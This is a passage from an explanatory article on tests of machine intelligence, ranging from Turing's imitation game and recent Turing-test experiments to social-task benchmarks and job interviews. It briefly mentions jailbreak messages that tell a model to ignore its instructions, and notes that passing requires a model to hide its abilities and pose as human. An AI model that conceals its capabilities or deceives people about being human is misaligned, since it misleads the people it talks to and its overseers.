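# Testing machine intelligence through social tasks: interviews, negotiation, persuasion and debate

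## What did Turing's conversation test measure, and why look beyond it?

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge converses by text with a hidden machine, and usually also a hidden person, then says which is human. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, calling it the "imitation game". No machine passed for decades, but large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, now do. Several researchers have since proposed more demanding tests, in which a machine might have to get through a job interview, negotiate a deal, change someone's mind or win a debate. The case for these tests rests largely on what the Turing test turned out to measure.

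### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a party game. The players are a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C has to work out which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. They send typewritten answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C. B's best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although A can also claim to be the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took A's part.

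Because the participants type, their bodies don't affect the result, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the respondent politely declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, a mistake a person might make. Two years earlier, Turing had sketched a version that used only chess. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) points out that chess was convenient because players can send their moves in written notation.

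By Turing's standard, a machine does well if interrogators go wrong about as often as they do when a man impersonates a woman. For this reason, the philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, takes the man-woman game to be part of the scoring, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) follows him. Later writers often use a 30% error rate as the pass mark instead. That figure comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Copeland also stresses that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Success would arguably be enough to show thought, but a machine could think in some very unhuman way and still fail. Turing anticipated this objection and called it "a very strong one".

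Turing changed the rules in a BBC radio discussion broadcast in January 1952, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one hidden party at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. It has to judge "quite a number of times", and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Turing also became more cautious in his forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand any chance with no questions barred. This need not contradict his 1950 forecast of fifty years, since misleading three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier.

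### Terms for describing such a test

Some vocabulary makes it easier to compare this test with others:

- The *candidate* is the machine or person whose performance is under test, such as the machine that takes A's part.
- The *counterpart* is whoever the candidate talks to, bargains with or argues against, such as a seller haggling over a used car.
- The *judge* scores the performance. Turing's interrogator is counterpart and judge at once, whereas an audience voting after a debate only judges.
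- The *human baseline* is the score of people doing the same task under the same rules, such as the man's success rate at passing for a woman.
- *Reliability* is how far a repeat of the test, or a different judge, would give the same score. A single juror's verdict on a single chat may be luck, which is a good reason to have a jury judge many times.
- *Validity* is how far the score measures what the tester says it measures. A typing test can give the same result every morning and still be no guide to a typist's honesty.

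### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the fullest results for language models. It was released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 with a longer experiment added. Earlier research by Jones, Bergen and colleagues used a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one hidden witness and says whether it is human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. Two-party scores are hard to interpret because an interrogator who tends to call everyone human will pass every machine. In the three-party version, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a person and can compare them directly.

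Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side on a split screen, one with a human and one with a machine, in messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human and give a reason. The software delayed the machines' replies so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, typically about eight messages long.

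Jones and Bergen varied both the machine and its instructions. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and they gave it useful background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

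The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
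| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

Removing the persona halved GPT-4.5's score. Undergraduates could then reliably tell both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from a fellow student, though the Prolific participants could not. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o reliably beat ELIZA in either group. Even so, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the standard in Turing's forecast without a persona, since their scores of 36% and 38% were above its 30% error rate.

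The fifteen-minute experiment addressed the concern that five minutes is too short. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, all of which ran the full time, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead, and the difference between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of extra time. LLaMa was tested at both lengths, which allows a fairer comparison. Its score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators had also done somewhat better against LLaMa when the conversation ran longer. Extra time may help interrogators a little, but after fifteen minutes they still could not reliably tell the human from either language model.

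### Why 73% means more than a tie

A score of 50% is hard to interpret because it could result from perfect imitation or from bored interrogators clicking at random. Jones and Bergen address this by comparison with ELIZA. Interrogators drawn from the same pool found the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

GPT-4.5's 73% needs less support of this kind, because interrogators who were only guessing would very rarely pick the machine as the human in nearly three games out of four. The interrogators noticed some difference between the two witnesses, but it led them to the wrong one. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 with its persona was distinguishable from a person, since interrogators who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time.

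A machine can be judged human more often than real people are. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that an interrogator compares each witness with a mental picture of how people behave and another of how AI behaves. Real people vary, and many fit the first picture badly, so a model with a well-chosen character can fit it better than most people do. The human baseline is somewhat suspect, though, because the human witnesses were being themselves while the machine played a role that had been tested beforehand. Jones and Bergen allow that people might have matched the model if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

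### What the interrogators were judging

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed the witness's opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The reasons judges gave for their verdicts follow the same pattern. The most common was linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept dodging questions. Some judges could only report a gut feeling. One of the reasons most often linked to a correct verdict was that the witness did not know something any AI would know, so to pass, a model has to hide much of what it can do.

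Interrogators did best with tactics that were not the most popular: typing nonsense or trying a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. The tactics themselves may work, but it is equally possible that sharper interrogators tend to choose them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because models learn from text in which many people describe both. Familiarity with chatbots gave no consistent advantage.

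These results make it doubtful that the score measures intelligence. An instruction to be shy and use slang doubled it while the underlying model stayed the same, and GPT-4o finished level with ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes the test as increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

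Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain a win. A model can fail for superficial reasons, but to win it has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it meets, and slang alone will not achieve that. They are partly right, because keeping up a character through unpredictable questions takes real command of language and some grasp of what the other person expects. But their argument doesn't establish how much of the score is due to these abilities. The test is a better measure of whether a program can stand in for a stranger online without anyone noticing, which matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of short written exchanges.

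### A thought experiment or a contest?

One defence of Turing is that he never meant anyone to use the game this way. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the 1950 paper sets out a thought experiment about the power of digital computers. Gonçalves traces the practical contest to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA and in 1966 described his experiment with it as a form of Turing's test. From the early 1990s, the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, attracted programs in the style of ELIZA.

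Part of the evidence that Turing meant the test as a thought experiment is that he kept changing its rules. In an earlier article, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four pairings for the parts of A and B: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. Such changes would be careless in the design of a practical experiment, but they are normal in a thought experiment. Turing had also been content with chess as a first testbed until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that real thinking required language. On this reading, he chose conversation because his critics demanded it.

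Gonçalves adds that Turing ruled out machines built specially to pass. A machine was supposed to learn, and to pick up human failings along the way. In 1951 Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange the machine's education so as to produce an intended result. A persona prompt selected for its success at fooling people looks very much like what he meant. Yet on the radio a year later, as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum, he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. The thought-experiment reading makes good sense of the paper's shifting rules, but Turing does seem to have expected a trial one day, since he wrote in 1950 that the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". That reading also defends Turing better than it defends his successors, because anyone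 who now reports a win rate is using the game as a measurement and has to explain what it measures.

### Tasks with an outcome

Much of the difficulty with the Turing test is that it produces only a judge's guess about who is human, and that guess depends on what people currently believe about machines. Other conversations have outcomes that testers can record without asking who seemed more human. A job interview ends in an offer or a rejection, a negotiation ends in a price or no deal, and an argument may change how strongly the listener agrees with a claim. Testers can also give people the same task to obtain a human baseline.

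The candidate also no longer has to pass for a person. This partly answers the objection Turing found so strong, since a machine that bargains well in an unhuman way still gets the better price. But it might get that price by lying about a rival offer, so a tester who wants to measure bargaining skill has to look at how the candidate reached the deal as well as the price.

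## Which tests have been proposed that use several social situations?

Most proposals to improve on Turing's test either make the conversation longer and harder or replace it with a collection of different tasks, a few of which involve dealing with other people. A *multi-situation test* puts the same candidate through several social tasks and reports a score for each task or one overall score. Few proposals fully meet this definition, but several meet part of it.

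### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity the winner chooses. Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), and they set a far stricter test than a five-minute chat.

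A three-person committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. The foils compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The rules allow the candidates to lie about their life stories.

The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank, the middle of its three, must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

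Even a perfect imitator could fail the ranking condition. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils and ranked them all at random, the computer would have an even chance of finishing in the top two, or somewhat better because ties count in its favour. More trials would reduce the role of luck, but the general rules don't specify how to combine their results.

Kurzweil has since repeated, in the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that a valid test lasts for hours and needs a judge who is "fairly sophisticated" about what computers can do. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games would therefore not settle the bet. The community forecast for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) puts the chance of a pass at 85%.

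A judge has time in two hours to set other social tasks inside the chat, such as haggling over an imaginary car or defending an unpopular opinion. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues for updating the single conversation instead of replacing it. Its enhanced version uses a dual-chat interface, and it argues that doing well on a well-designed Turing test takes human-level intelligence across diverse tasks. Whether a test demands this depends on what the judges ask, and in most of Jones and Bergen's games they made small talk. A judge who set other social tasks would still score only how human each candidate seemed.

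### The 2015 workshop

Other researchers abandoned tests based on a single conversation, partly because of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In June 2014 it fooled about a third of its judges in five-minute chats, and many news reports announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. It succeeded largely by evading questions. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* reports that when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now.

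In January 2015 the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and the roboticist Manuela Veloso brought about 50 researchers to Austin, Texas, to plan an alternative to the Turing test. Marcus recalls in Scientific American that the three first looked for a single replacement, then decided that intelligence, like athletic ability, has no one ultimate test. Vice's *Forget the Turing Test, We Need a Turing Championship* adds that variety might also make cheating harder, because people can exploit the rules of any single test, but a program will have more trouble bluffing its way through several that require different abilities.

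The journalist Jia You reported in Science that the organisers of the planned Turing Championship hoped to narrow the proposals to between three and five competitions and hold trials by early 2016. Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* reports that Marcus also imagined machines competing one day in a "Turing Decathlon".

One plainly social proposal came from Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, who wanted to pair computers with people in group activities such as drawing up health care plans. To work well in a team, a machine would have to understand its teammates' preferences, share information appropriately and cope with uncertainty. Unlike Turing's interrogator, the teammates would have a job to do besides spotting the machine. But as Jia You describes it, the test would still be whether they overlooked the fact that their partner wasn't human, not whether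 the team produced a good plan.

The Winograd Schema Challenge, the event closest to being ready, had no social element. A machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big." Four systems competed in 2016 on 60 such questions, and the best got 58% right. The pass mark was 90%, which language models have since exceeded.

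The special issue of AI Magazine that followed the workshop has much the same emphasis. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduces thirteen articles, whose proposals include school exams, questions about videos, building things from a bag of parts and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Two of the articles deal more with social ability. One proposes a decathlon with some social events, and the other proposes a test of how well machines understand people's feelings.

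### The I-athlon

Three IBM researchers, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), proposed the decathlon in *I-athlon*. Murray Campbell had earlier helped to build the chess computer Deep Blue. They complain that the Turing test rewards deception, covers little besides language, relies on subjective judgement and gives no good measure of gradual progress. They also say it takes a great deal of human work, and give the Kapor–Kurzweil bet as an example.

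They would replace it with a series of events, each testing a few abilities together. If an event tested only one ability, someone could enter a "switch system", a set of narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one for each event. Software would generate new test cases for every event at several levels of difficulty and mark the answers. Each case would depend on a starting number, or seed, so other researchers could repeat the test exactly by using the same seed.

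All events would use the same five-level scale. Large numbers of people would take the tests, probably on their phones, to provide the human baseline for levels one to four. Level five would mean superhuman performance, set at some fixed margin above level four. A standard formula would turn the levels into an overall score. As in the Olympic decathlon, an all-rounder could lose every event to a specialist and still come first overall. Adams and colleagues concede that people may struggle to agree on how much each event should count.

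They sketch 21 possible events, including language translation, audio understanding and planning. Four have some social content:

- **Collaboration.** The candidate reads about a group of agents with different abilities and describes how they could reach a goal within limits on time, energy or cost.
- **Competition.** The candidate describes how each of two opposing teams should attack and defend.
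- **Interaction.** The candidate reads part of a dialogue and predicts what comes next. Alternatively, it receives a jumble of anonymous statements and works out who made each one, and in what order.
- **Initiative.** The candidate organises and directs a group of agents who differ in their abilities, goals and attitudes.

Only Initiative requires the candidate to interact with others. In the other three, the candidate describes or predicts what others will do, and it might predict every line of a negotiation but still negotiate badly. The article also explains in more detail how four events might be marked automatically, but these involve stacking blocks, putting video frames in order, controlling a virtual body and identifying objects. It gives no comparable scheme for marking a social event.

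### Emotion, trust and betrayal

In *The Social-Emotional Turing Challenge*, Jarrold and Yeh (2016) focus on a single social ability, which they call affective theory of mind and which involves working out what other people feel and why, including their motives and desires. They present a five-step method for testing it, some early attempts to apply the method, and countermeasures against cheating. They also point out that questions about feelings and motives are partly a matter of interpretation. If a man leaves a party without saying goodbye, for example, he may be hurt, bored or ill, and several answers could be equally good. Even a reliable test of this ability would leave out much of social skill, since someone can understand why a person is upset without being able to calm them down.

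Alexei Samsonovich, a professor at the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, proposed a live test in the same year. A person and a program each control a character in a simple computer game. *Researcher proposes social emotions test for artificial intelligence* (2016) lists some of the possible moves: a player can hit the other, push them aside, greet them, make way for them, or help them out of a trap. The players may come to trust each other through these moves, or one may start to lead and the other to follow. The games also involve betrayal, according to Popular Science's *The AI Bots Are About To Get Emotional*.

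The machine does well if players want to rescue it ahead of the average human player. Researchers would also measure many features of each player's behavior, and the machine's measurements should eventually be statistically identical to a person's.

The rescue choice is an attractive measure because nobody has to rate anyone's emotional intelligence. But the two criteria conflict, since a player whom people prefer to the average human is presumably not behaving like one. A machine might also be rescued because it faked loyalty. Samsonovich ultimately wanted to build a machine with something equivalent to human consciousness, and players' fondness for a character would be poor evidence that he had succeeded.

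Later work in this line has been small in scale. *Modeling Behavior of Virtual Actors* (Chubarov and Azarnov, 2018) presents what its subtitle calls a "limited Turing test" for social-emotional intelligence. In *A virtual actor with socially emotional behavior* (2021), Samsonovich, Tsarkov and Yenikeyev had 20 college students interact with a virtual pet penguin. They concluded that their model could make such a character believable and socially attractive, and that making its behaviour partly random did not change the general result. This is a much weaker result than people choosing to rescue a character ahead of another person.

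### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI can make money rather than whether it can imitate a person. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and shipping firms, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could approve certain steps, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI would do the rest.

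Suleyman wanted to know what a machine can do, rather than whether it is intelligent. He wanted a warning of the arrival of what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and a fully general intelligence. At that stage companies could leave much of their business to AI, with a small team of managers checking its work.

This test is partly social, because the AI has to reach agreements with suppliers who have their own interests. But the final sum also depends on the product, the timing and luck, so it is a poor measure of how well the AI negotiated. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the million is revenue or profit, which are very different amounts for a retailer.

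The pass mark is also hard to interpret. Suleyman gives no human baseline, and very few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a failure would show little. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) questions what a single success would show, since people who have made a million often fail with their next company, and asks how many times the AI would have to succeed.

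Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away, although he also called for a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone tried it for real. The writer Jackson Fall had already run a much smaller experiment in March 2023, when he gave GPT-4 $100 and told it to act as an entrepreneur called HustleGPT. ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* describes its opening plan, in which Fall would buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products with links to online shops. Suleyman's test requires much more than a strategy and some website copy.

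A July 2026 plan by the startup Skyfall AI comes closer. Skyfall wants to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million. According to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), its AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement. The founders first tested it on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. However, Skyfall's AI would inherit a product and paying customers, which Suleyman's would have to find for itself. Forecasters on Metaculus give an AI only a 12% chance of carrying out Suleyman's instruction before 2030. They evidently think a machine could much more easily pass for human through hours of questioning.

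### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some proposals take a single kind of social task as the test. Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test and Nils Nilsson's older employment test use work, and another proposed successor to the Turing test uses debate. For persuasion, *PerSo* (2026) draws on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. A language model has two tasks:

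1. It infers the mental state of the person whom the others are trying to persuade.
2. It reads the original post with two replies, one more persuasive than the other, and gives each a score. Whichever it scores higher counts as its choice.

*PerSo* classes the second task as a measure of behavioural intelligence. That seems too generous, because a model can recognise the better of two arguments without writing one or adjusting it when the other person objects.

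Other recent work covers more tasks but fewer social situations. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran an imitation test with six tasks. Three used language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three used vision (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting attention). They collected data from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Researchers can evidently run a test with many tasks on a large scale, but conversation was the only task in which a candidate had to deal with someone else.

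*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the test that uses only AI models, with no human participants. One model, B, chats with a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different model, A, instructed to imitate B. A passes if the probability that B identifies its partner correctly is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above guessing.

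Mitropolsky and colleagues tried this with nine language models and gave each a rating like a chess player's. The ratings broadly agreed with the models' rankings on ordinary benchmarks. The judging models also asked more science and logic questions than people do in Turing tests. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the judging of live conversations. But an able model may fail because it has had no contact with the model it must imitate. In the extreme case, B could ask for a password that only copies of B have. They therefore also ran a version in which A can question a copy of B beforehand.

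None of these tests puts the same candidate through an interview, a negotiation, a persuasion task and a debate. The simulations SOTOPIA and Concordia come closer because they have language models act out many different social encounters. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises a broader argument in *Science* against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

### How the designs compare

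In the table, "live" means that the candidate deals with a counterpart who can respond to it.

| Test | Live or recorded | Scoring | Must the candidate pass as human? | Tasks known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet (2002) | Live interviews | Three human judges | Yes | Format only; judges choose the questions |
| Teamwork challenge (2015) | Live group work | Reactions of human teammates | Yes, in that teammates should overlook that it is a machine | Type of activity |
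| I-athlon (2016) | Mostly prepared material | Automatic | No | Types of event, but not individual cases |
| Rescue game (2016) | Live play | Players' choices and automatic measurements | Partly; its behaviour should match people's | Yes |
| Million-dollar test (2023) | Live business | Money made | No | The goal, but not the dealings it will involve |
| ChangeMyView tasks (2026) | Recorded discussions | Automatic | No | Yes |
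| Generalized Turing Test (2026) | Live chat between machines | AI judge | No; it must pass as another AI model | Format only |

The main disagreement is about scoring. Adams and colleagues wanted software to do as much of it as possible. They argued that human bias had made the results of Turing tests unpredictable, and that a test that needs people can't accommodate machines that work much faster than people can interact with them. Campbell told Scientific American that automation would make testing efficient and reproducible, and would free researchers from using human intelligence, "with all its cognitive biases", as the standard.

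This works well for a puzzle with blocks, because software can check whether the tower has reached the right height. Social tasks seldom have a right answer that software can check. The I-athlon's Interaction event uses what the people in a recorded dialogue said next as the right answer, but a candidate may lose marks for a wiser reply. The event would reward candidates for predicting what people usually say, which brings back some of the imitation that Adams and colleagues wanted to remove.

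Live tests can still have objective scores if they record an outcome, such as the money in an account or which player somebody rescued. They are much harder to repeat exactly. A researcher can run a puzzle again from the same seed, but a supplier who has already been through a negotiation will remember it, and a different supplier may drive a harder bargain. To get a dependable score, the tester has to average over many counterparts, which takes the kind of human labour the I-athlon was meant to avoid. Using machines as counterparts would save that labour, but the score would then measure how well the candidate handles machines.

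Developers can train a system for the tasks they expect. *The flawed Turing test* recommends using varied tests and keeping them secret, just as machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data. It also recommends changing the conditions and being deliberately "unfair" to expose systems with narrow training. As a compromise, the I-athlon makes the types of event public but generates new cases for each test. Recorded social material offers less protection. For example, ChangeMyView discussions are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them, including the posters' verdicts.

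### Is a new test needed?

In June 2014, the month Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test, someone in an online discussion about designing a better test objected that nobody needed one. They argued that the Turing test had inspired programs useful only for passing it, and that a successor might do the same, or might be so hard that machines passed it only long after other kinds of AI had transformed the world. People would recognise a powerful AI by what it achieved anyway, so developers would do better to work on real problems.

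Another participant agreed that narrow systems could be powerful but still saw two uses for a successor. First, it could help identify general AI as the line between narrow and general systems blurred. If a program built to trade shares started asking good questions about business ethics, for instance, it would clearly have become more than a trading program. Second, a successor could give developers of AI that deals with people, such as customer-service systems and hotel concierges, a target that was harder to game. The objector answered that a concierge has to look after guests, not trick them into thinking it is human, and that a general intelligence might never try to learn how to pass as a person.

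That answer is persuasive about imitation, but it is weaker against tests of other social tasks. A program that can only pose as a teenager has little use, but one built only to pass a negotiation test can at least negotiate under similar conditions. Suleyman's proposal largely meets the objection, because passing his test would itself be a real achievement.

Achievements are hard to interpret on their own, though. A company may publicise the deals its AI wins and keep quiet about the ones it loses, and outsiders can't tell how a person would have done in the same position. A tester can count the failures and give people the same task for comparison. It is harder to show that a system is general, because one trained for every event might do well in all of them and still do badly in a situation its developers had not foreseen.

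## Can a job interview test a machine?

A job interview is a conversation, like Turing's test, but the interviewer wants to know whether the candidate can do the work, not whether it is human. Psychologists have studied for decades how well interviews predict job performance, but their evidence comes from human applicants. A machine may give excellent answers for reasons that have little to do with how it would perform in the job.

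### What interviews predict about people

In a *structured interview*, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. Personnel psychologists test how well each kind works by correlating interview scores with measures of job performance. They call this correlation the interview's validity, a narrower sense of the word than the general one. A correlation of 0 would mean the interview was no guide to performance, and 1 would mean it was a perfect guide.

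For years the standard figures came from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares those figures with the lower estimates the same team had published a year earlier. In the table below, a work sample is a test in which applicants do part of the job.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
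|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |

About nine settings in ten should have a correlation above the low end. The last column converts the average 2022 correlation into how often an employer would pick the better of two applicants, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a structured interview, this is about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That edge is useful over hundreds of hires, but more than a third of the choices are still wrong. Results also vary widely between settings. The middle 80% of correlations for structured interviews run from .18 to .66, which means picking the better worker between 56% and 73% of the time.

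Critics of the new estimates disagree with how they handle a statistical correction. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, who tend to differ less from one another than applicants do. This narrowing lowers the correlation, so earlier researchers adjusted their estimates upwards. Sackett and colleagues objected that about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired using the test under study, so there was usually little narrowing to correct. Oh, Le and Roth replied that narrowing can still matter in such studies. Sackett and colleagues accept that it does in extreme cases, such as when an employer used a very similar test and hired no more than a tenth of applicants. But they make no correction where they lack a sound basis for one, so some of their estimates may be a little low.

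What an interview measures also depends on the questions. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, argues that an interview is a method that employers can use to assess almost any attribute. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found that interview scores correlate less strongly with cognitive ability than earlier analyses had suggested. So even in a person, a strong interview isn't simply a sign of high intelligence.

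Applicants also have good reason to exaggerate. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* found that many embellished their qualifications and defended this as necessary in an unpredictable environment. An AI system scored them as highly as applicants who truthfully claimed the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked them down. Yet *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* reports that people detect this kind of deception with only limited accuracy. Both findings can be true, because an evaluator may find an answer slightly unconvincing without knowing which part is false.

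### When a machine supplies the answers

Some applicants now get their answers from AI. ERE's *Why the Entire Selection Process is Losing Its Signal* (2026) reports that the share of applicants who said they used generative AI for assessments rose from under 3% in late 2024 to nearly 19% a year later. Experiments that imitate this practice show how interviewers score a machine's answers when they believe the answers are a person's own.

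*How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* describes an experiment that Mike Mroczka ran on interviewing.io, a website where software engineers practise job interviews. He recruited experienced engineers who were looking for senior jobs and told them to rely on ChatGPT instead of their own skill. The professional interviewers, who could hear the candidates but not see them, thought the study was about how predictable their own decisions were. Some interviewers took questions straight from LeetCode, a public collection of programming exercises, some changed the LeetCode questions slightly, and others asked original ones.

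Mroczka had 32 usable interviews. Candidates passed 73% of those with copied questions (8 of 11), 67% with modified questions (6 of 9) and 25% with original questions (3 of 12). The usual pass rate for practice interviews on the site was 53%. No interviewer reported suspecting cheating, although the exit survey gave them several chances to, and 72% were confident in their hiring decision. When a candidate couldn't follow ChatGPT's answer and struggled, the interviewer blamed a lack of practice.

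Mroczka calls the 73% significantly higher than the usual rate, but if eleven ordinary candidates each had a 53% chance of passing, at least eight would pass about one time in six. The difference between copied and original questions is less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that this early version of ChatGPT relied heavily on having seen similar problems. Mroczka also had to discard two interviews because the supposedly original question was a well-known problem with a new story.

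Information Age's *Aussie job seekers using genAI to cheat in interviews* reports on a larger experiment, a Canadian study of 245 people in mock interviews recorded on video. Those who used ChatGPT scored considerably higher for content and overall performance but were rated lower for honesty, even if they had edited the answers. ERE describes an experiment, possibly the same one, in which the whole benefit came from what people said, not how they said it. Reading ChatGPT's words aloud worked as well as personalising them.

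HR Daily Advisor's *Can Interviewers Tell if Candidates Are Using AI?* reports that interviewers in a live video experiment by the assessment firm PDRI could detect candidates who relied entirely on AI, partly because of vague answers and repeated buzzwords. It gives no detection rate. The AI did better on technical questions than on questions about past behaviour, which may help explain why Mroczka's interviewers noticed nothing. Correct code looks much the same whoever wrote it, but a story about a difficult colleague needs convincing details.

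In all these experiments, a person delivered the machine's answers, so the scores measure the two together. The person could supply a natural voice or leave out an absurd suggestion, but could also slow the machine down or misunderstand it. One of Mroczka's participants gave a perfect solution, which alone would have given an interviewer no reason to doubt the participant or ChatGPT. The participant then struggled to explain how the solution's running time would grow, because ChatGPT's analysis of that was wrong.

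### An employer whose test stopped working

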